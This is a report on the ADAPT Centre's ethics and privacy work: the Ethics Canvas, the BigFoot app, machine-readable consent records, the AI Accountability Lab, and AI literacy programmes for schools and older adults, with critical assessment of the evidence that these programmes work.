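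Unlike the Ethics Canvas, many of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for engineers. But Wong and colleagues also found that toolkit makers urged people to involve outsiders without explaining how, and expected reflection and discussion to change organisations without a theory of how. The ninth block of the Ethics Canvas has the same weakness. A junior engineer can write there that the company should stop using patients' letters, but the sheet has no space for who could approve the change, or what to do if that person refuses. The Open Data Institute goes a little further by advising teams to involve senior people from the start.

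In *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, Hollanek draws on earlier reviews to argue that most toolkits are based on too simple an idea of ethics to change much. The Ethics Canvas could be an exception. Hollanek prefers tools whose creators refuse to turn ethics into box-ticking for engineers or to separate it from politics. By that standard, the canvas's open-ended prompts are a strength, but its treatment of politics is weaker, because a team can fill in "Group conflicts" without considering who has power over whom.

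In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) looked much more closely at what a team does after a workshop. Rattay spent five weeks with technical teams in a major European city, attended other meetings online, and concentrated on one team of five. They were using the city's own toolkit, which has a similar format to the Ethics Canvas. On a large poster, a team writes what its project is for, connects it with the city's published values, lists the risks and chooses ways to reduce them.

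The workshops did affect the team's work, largely through a data scientist whom the researchers call Nadine. She rewrote ideas from the poster as tasks in the backlog, the list from which the team planned its work every three weeks. She said this was the only way to get them done. When the team suggested considering users with more complicated accessibility needs, she made it a task and added that a designer should take part, in case somebody forgot. The Ethics Canvas doesn't assign this job to anyone, so what a team writes under "What can we do?" may never reach the people who plan its work.

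Noticing more problems also made the work harder. The team developed software to measure the usable width of pavements for wheelchair users, then realised that the city could use it to fine people for badly parked bicycles. Later, while the team was planning a route-finding app for people with impaired mobility, Nadine wondered whether it would reduce pressure on the city to fix its streets. The team had no authority over fines or street repairs.

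Rattay and colleagues call the result moral stress, the anxiety of people who are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. Reviewing one another's work relieved some of this stress, but the wider organisation had no way of dealing with the rest. The city had spent five years putting its principles into practice and employed ethics specialists to run the workshops, while a start-up that downloads the Ethics Canvas gets only a sheet of paper and a handbook.

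## What else does ADAPT do in ethics and privacy, and whom does it train?

The Ethics Canvas came out of ADAPT's Ethics and Privacy initiative, whose members also organised public lectures and built an app that shows people what their social media accounts reveal about them. ADAPT's researchers now continue that work mostly under other names. Their public teaching is mainly about AI and is aimed mainly at teachers, pupils and the general public. ADAPT counts more than 85,000 participants, but there is little published evidence of what they learned.

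### Lectures, a white paper and six research areas

According to the ADAPT Centre's *Ethics & Privacy Series*, the initiative brought together researchers from inside and outside the centre, in fields including computer science, law, ethics and sociology. They organised public events, promoted ADAPT's research on ethics and privacy, and coordinated apps meant to get people thinking about both.

The lectures ranged from philosophy to competition policy. The ADAPT Centre's *Ethics & Privacy* news archive lists "Recasting Private Power: Tech Giants as Digital Utilities" and a talk on value sensitive design, one of the theories behind the canvas. Shannon Vallor, an American philosopher known for applying virtue ethics to technology, also spoke. ADAPT put recordings on YouTube.

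The initiative also published a white paper, "Ethics of ADAPT", about the centre's own research. On its lecture series page, ADAPT describes the paper as an early, concise overview of the ethical challenges in that research. In *Ethics & Privacy*, a later summary for the public, ADAPT credits it with "complete transparency" about where the research is going. The first description is more believable, because an early overview can't be completely transparent about the direction of research that continued for years afterwards.

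The initiative listed six research areas:

- the ethics of personalisation
- privacy in the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects that collect and send data
- ethics in developing health apps
- a software agent that manages a person's digital footprint
- machine-readable terms and conditions
- turning legislation into policies that software can enforce

The last three would use software to help protect privacy, since few people have time to read every notice they agree to. ADAPT's researchers took this idea as far as BigFoot, an app, and a format for recording consent.

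### BigFoot

Kevin Koidl, who later worked on the 2018 paper about the canvas, developed the BigFoot app with AYLIEN, a Dublin start-up, and they showed it at Science Gallery Dublin in February 2015. Users logged in to Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, and the app collected their likes, comments and preferences. Silicon Republic reported in September 2015 that the app analysed how positive users' comments were and what music and films they liked, then displayed general predictions about them, like those a marketing company might make.

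Users also answered questions about their habits, including whether they would sell their data and for how much. The app used the answers and the social media data to produce a grade from A to E. Finally, users took psychometric tests. The researchers planned to compare the test results with the social media data to see whether people's online personas matched their personalities (Deane, 2015, *Computer scientists' app measures our online footprints*).

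The grades were not very reliable. In Deane's account, A meant a "very shy" Bigfoot and E a King Kong whose footprint anyone could see. By September the scale had apparently been reversed. Owen Conlan, a Trinity professor, got a B and an orangutan-sized footprint, and would have got an A if the Facebook connection had been working. A user could therefore look more private because the app had failed to read an account.

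When the team launched a wider BigFoot campaign for Data Protection Day in January 2016, ADAPT Centre (2016) added that the app was meant to advise people on adjusting their privacy settings to their needs. The announcement contains no example of this advice. It is also somewhat awkward that people must give an app access to three accounts to find out whether they share too much.

By January 2017, 200 people had tried BigFoot, according to ADAPT Centre's *Find your BigFoot with Digital Footprint App* (2017). That October the team held three free evening workshops on transparency, trust, and privacy and control, with funding from Science Foundation Ireland. The announcements do not report whether people's personas matched their personalities or whether anyone changed a privacy setting, though the team could easily have asked the 200 users about their settings a month later.

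### Consent that software can read

Harshvardhan Pandit, who helped design the canvas and its data vocabulary, has taken a similar approach to privacy law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, an organisation that relies on people's consent must be able to demonstrate that they gave it. Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024), in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*, set out a way to record consent so that different computer systems can interpret the records. They combined an international specification, which lists the information to record, with the Data Privacy Vocabulary, an open set of terms for concepts such as purposes, types of data and legal roles.

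Suppose the company that translates hospital discharge instructions asks patients for permission to train its software on their letters. Each consent record would have four parts:

| Part | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Header | The record's identifier and the version of the format |
| Processing | The purpose (training the software), the data (the letter), where and how long the company keeps it, the patient's rights, and a link to the notice the patient saw |
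| Parties | The patient, the company and anyone else who receives the letter |
| Events | The dates on which the patient gave consent and, if it happens, withdrew it |

Before each round of training, a program could check the records and leave out the letters of patients who had withdrawn. The company could also give each patient a copy of the record, called a receipt.

Pandit and colleagues compare the fields with the GDPR's requirements article by article, which is good evidence that the format can hold the necessary information. They also say that a record is not enough to establish that consent was valid. It need not reproduce how the company presented the notice, and the field for how the patient expressed consent is optional. If a nurse hurried a patient into signing a form he couldn't read, the record could still show no sign of a problem.

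No law requires consent receipts, but Pandit and colleagues argue that a decision to consent is itself personal data, so people could use their existing right to data portability to demand a machine-readable copy. This reading of the law is reasonable but not established.

Pandit co-chairs the World Wide Web Consortium group that maintains the vocabulary. The international specification was under revision in July 2026, according to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies*.

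### Who does this work now

The ADAPT Centre still uses "Ethics & Privacy" as a news category on its website, but it describes the original initiative mostly in the past tense and names no current leader for it. David Lewis, who coordinated the canvas, was ADAPT's director in January 2024. John Kelleher had taken over by July 2024 and was still director in April 2026. Laura Grehan leads education and public engagement.

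The main addition is the AI Accountability Lab, founded at Trinity in 2024 by Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for auditing AI models and their training datasets. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Accountability Lab* describes it as part of ADAPT's community and based in the School of Computer Science and Statistics. The lab started with just under €1.5 million from the AI Collaborative, Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. Pandit is now a research fellow there, which connects the lab to some of the older work on privacy.

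Unlike teams using the canvas, Birhane's group audits systems that other people have built, especially those used on vulnerable groups. It also studies "corporate capture", in which companies gain control over their own regulation. Outside auditors can publish a problem that the company would rather ignore, but they usually lack the inside knowledge that Brey valued in engineers.

ADAPT also has a five-year agreement on AI safety with the University of Pittsburgh's institute for cyber law, policy and security, according to Trinity College Dublin's *ADAPT Centre and University of Pittsburgh sign MOU on AI Safety* (2024) and Pitt Cyber's *ADAPT Centre at Trinity College Dublin and University of Pittsburgh Sign MOU*. "Safety" here includes bias, misinformation, regulation and digital literacy. The partners planned to exchange staff and students and hold free public lectures.

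Some of this has happened. Trinity College Dublin's *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* reports that David Hickton, the Pittsburgh institute's founding director, became a visiting professor in Trinity's law school in May 2025. Both organisations are also partners in Cyber Citizens, a two-year programme led by University College Dublin and funded by Research Ireland. At the programme's first youth panel, in June 2026, 13- to 17-year-olds discussed life online, according to Trinity College Dublin's *News and Events* (2026). The 2024 announcement also promised an AI safety assessment, but neither of these activities is one.

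In headlines on its news pages, the ADAPT Centre credits its researchers with helping to shape AI policy in Ireland and Europe. The best evidence is their appointments. According to AI Accountability Lab's *People*, Birhane has served on Ireland's AI Advisory Council and the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, and the European Data Protection Board has nominated Pandit as a technical expert. Pandit and colleagues also presented their work on consent to the European Commission unit responsible for the GDPR's implementation. ADAPT's researchers clearly have access to policy-makers, but it is harder to say which rules their advice has changed.

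Trinity College Dublin has since set up a Centre for Digital Security and Societal Resilience. In April 2026, it announced that ADAPT and the Azure Forum would work together on cyber security, AI governance and democratic resilience to support the new centre's aims (*ADAPT Centre and Azure Forum for Contemporary Security Strategy to collaborate*, 2026).

### Researchers and companies

ADAPT has published less about its training for researchers and companies than about its work with schools. Researchers from PROTECT, a European training network, joined ADAPT's staff for a public discussion called "Who should I trust with my data?" TSPA's announcement, *ADAPT Citizens' Think-In on Data Ethics, Privacy and Trust*, shows them helping to inform the public but does not describe the training they received.

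INTEGRITY was an EU project on responsible research in which ADAPT was a leading partner. *AI in My Life*, by Bendechache, Tal and colleagues, explains that the project taught students across Europe to deal with plagiarism, work in large research groups and report other people's misconduct. This training is useful, but it concerns how researchers behave more than how their inventions affect people.

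In July 2018, ADAPT sponsored a two-day workshop at Trinity on methods for practising ethics in research and innovation. The announcement, Internet Society's *Ethics in Research and Innovation* (2018), describes an audience of experts from universities, companies and civil society. It does not mention the canvas, which would have suited the programme well.

ADAPT's news pages also list an "Ethics, Privacy and Cybersecurity Workshop for Business". In October 2023 ADAPT advertised a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on ethical AI in software development, where participants would discuss current practice and then design something together. The notices give no attendance figures or results for either event.

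According to a headline on the ADAPT Centre's website, Lewis discussed the canvas in preparation for the Responsible Innovation Summit, but there is no documented session in which ADAPT's staff took a company through the canvas's nine blocks.

### Teachers

ADAPT has a much larger programme for schools and the public, most of it under the name #DiscussAI, a campaign it started in September 2021. These are the main courses:

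| Programme | Audience | Format | Partners and supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Literacy in the Classroom | Post-primary teachers and student teachers | Half-day workshop, 90-minute online course, or both | Dublin City University, Google |
| AI in My Life | Transition Year pupils, mostly aged 15 or 16 | Four lessons of 40 to 60 minutes, or a 90-minute taster | Dublin City University, Science Foundation Ireland, Amazon Web Services |
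| Technology in My Life | Primary pupils aged 10 to 13 | Seven lessons of 30 to 45 minutes and a final project | Mary Immaculate College, Science Foundation Ireland |
| Age-Friendly AI | Older adults | Workshops with a talk, discussion and exhibits | Technological University Dublin |

The online course for teachers has two modules, "AI Literacy" and "AI and Ethics". More than seventy teachers and school leaders attended the first workshop, held at Google's Dublin offices in November 2024. By October 2025, more than 340 teachers had taken part, and ADAPT planned to train another 500 and add an Irish-language version of the course. More than 1,000 teachers and student teachers have now taken part, according to ADAPT Centre's *AI Literacy in the Classroom*, so ADAPT has passed its training target.

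According to the same page, 95% of workshop participants said they were better able to explain the principles of AI literacy and ethics, and 90% felt more confident discussing AI with their students. ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT's 'AI Literacy' Programme Scales Up to Reach Hundreds More Teachers* (2025) reports almost the same results. Teachers evidently like the training. But ADAPT does not say how many answered, and a teacher can feel confident and still explain AI wrongly. A short test before and after the workshop would be more informative than these self-reports.

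Google's role also calls for some caution because it sells the kind of AI tools that teachers are learning to assess. ADAPT and Dublin City University developed the content with a panel of teachers, and there is no evidence that Google influenced it. An independent review would still be useful.

### Secondary and primary pupils

AI in My Life was originally planned as a more ambitious course than the present one. Bendechache and colleagues planned 15 weeks of workshops, totalling 20 hours, for 500 Dublin teenagers from schools in disadvantaged areas. They invited 24 pupils and four teachers to help develop the course in three online sessions. In one session, pupils would use Apply Magic Sauce, a Cambridge tool, to see the psychological profile it built from social media data, which is similar to what BigFoot did.

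The published feedback covers only the first session. Everyone who answered seemed to enjoy it, and 56.3% rated the instructors excellent, 25% very good and 18.8% good. With at most 24 pupils, those percentages are possible only if 16 responded. Most said the session had motivated them to learn more about AI and privacy. An outside consultant was going to evaluate the whole course, but no results seem to be public.

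ADAPT launched the programme nationally in May 2022 with a target of 1,500 pupils. Teachers now deliver it themselves as a set of separate lessons. ADAPT Centre's *AI and Ethics* (2026) sets out the ethics lesson minute by minute. Pupils first agree on a definition of ethics, then work in pairs to write two rules for a scientist creating an AI bot. The teacher then presents the EU's seven guidelines for trustworthy AI.

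Next, the class takes up one of three cases. In one, a pupil called Alex runs out of time and uses ChatGPT to summarise a book and write his reflection on it. One group defends Alex, another speaks for the teacher, and a third acts as an ethics board that questions both sides and decides on a fair consequence. The other two cases are about China's social credit system and a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash.

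The lesson is lively, and the exercise about Alex makes pupils argue for a position and then settle on a rule. But the guide wrongly describes the seven guidelines as "now law under the EU AI Act". They are still voluntary, although the Act makes some related duties binding on certain systems. The guide also gives 22% as data centres' share of Ireland's energy use, when the figure is for electricity. These errors are more serious than they would be in most lesson plans because ADAPT tells teachers they need no prior knowledge of AI and gives them a script to read.

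For younger children, ADAPT and Mary Immaculate College launched Technology in My Life in June 2023 and released the full materials in January 2024. Pupils record their thoughts in zines, small booklets they make themselves and can take home to show their parents. In one lesson from Mary Immaculate College's *Lesson plans* (2024), Mary asks Alexa for help with maths, Cian gets help with Irish from friends on TikTok, and Alissa, who has neither a phone nor Alexa, asks her mother about spellings. The class discusses which of them is being most ethical, and there is no correct answer.

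ADAPT promotes this as a course in AI ethics, but the manual is mostly about phones, social media and homework. That may be sensible for ten-year-olds. Irish Tech News' *Free course materials to help schools tackle AI ethics* reports that schools had "successfully trialled" the materials, but gives no figures for how many pupils took part or what they learned. In the last lesson, pupils discuss whether they now know how to use technology ethically, which again measures their confidence.

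Neither the guide to the ethics lesson nor the primary manual includes the Ethics Canvas, which is understandable because the canvas is for people with a project and most pupils don't have one. But in another primary lesson, groups redesign Snapchat so that people are less likely to use it to hurt others. A simplified canvas would fit there, because pupils could first use it to list who gets hurt and how.

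### The public

At Citizens' Think-Ins, members of the public discuss AI and data with researchers. In November 2024, ADAPT also ran an Ethics Studio at Beta, a Dublin festival of art and technology, on ethical questions in technology. There are no published attendance figures or evaluations for the studio.

ADAPT counts more than 85,000 participants across the whole campaign, a total that Sheridan (2026) repeats in *#DiscussAI*. It includes both people who completed a course and visitors to a pop-up museum, who guess whether a person or an AI made a picture. Sheridan also writes that evaluation shows participants gain a deeper understanding of AI, but gives no figures and does not explain how this was measured.

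The most detailed evaluation is of Age-Friendly AI. Kelly, Clarke and colleagues, in *Age-Friendly AI*, describe workshops that 252 older adults attended at five places in Ireland from January 2025. After a talk about how AI works and where it goes wrong, participants discussed it in groups of five or six and tried out exhibits, including a talking mechanical mask. The researchers compared surveys from before and after the workshop for 81 of them:

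| Self-rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good or very good understanding of how AI works | 10.1% | 88.6% |
| Comfortable or very comfortable sharing views on AI | 49% | 80.7% |

The change in self-rated understanding is so large that it probably reflects something real, even though people tend to give kind answers to hosts who have just spent hours with them. There was no comparison group, knowledge test or later follow-up, and the 81 respondents were about a third of those who attended.

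The participants were also an unusual group. About 70% had been to college or university, and more than half rated their digital skills as good or very good. But Kelly and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of people over 65 in Ireland lack basic digital skills. They hope to reach 60,000 older adults by training librarians and community workers to give the course, and many of these learners will find it much harder than the first 252 did.
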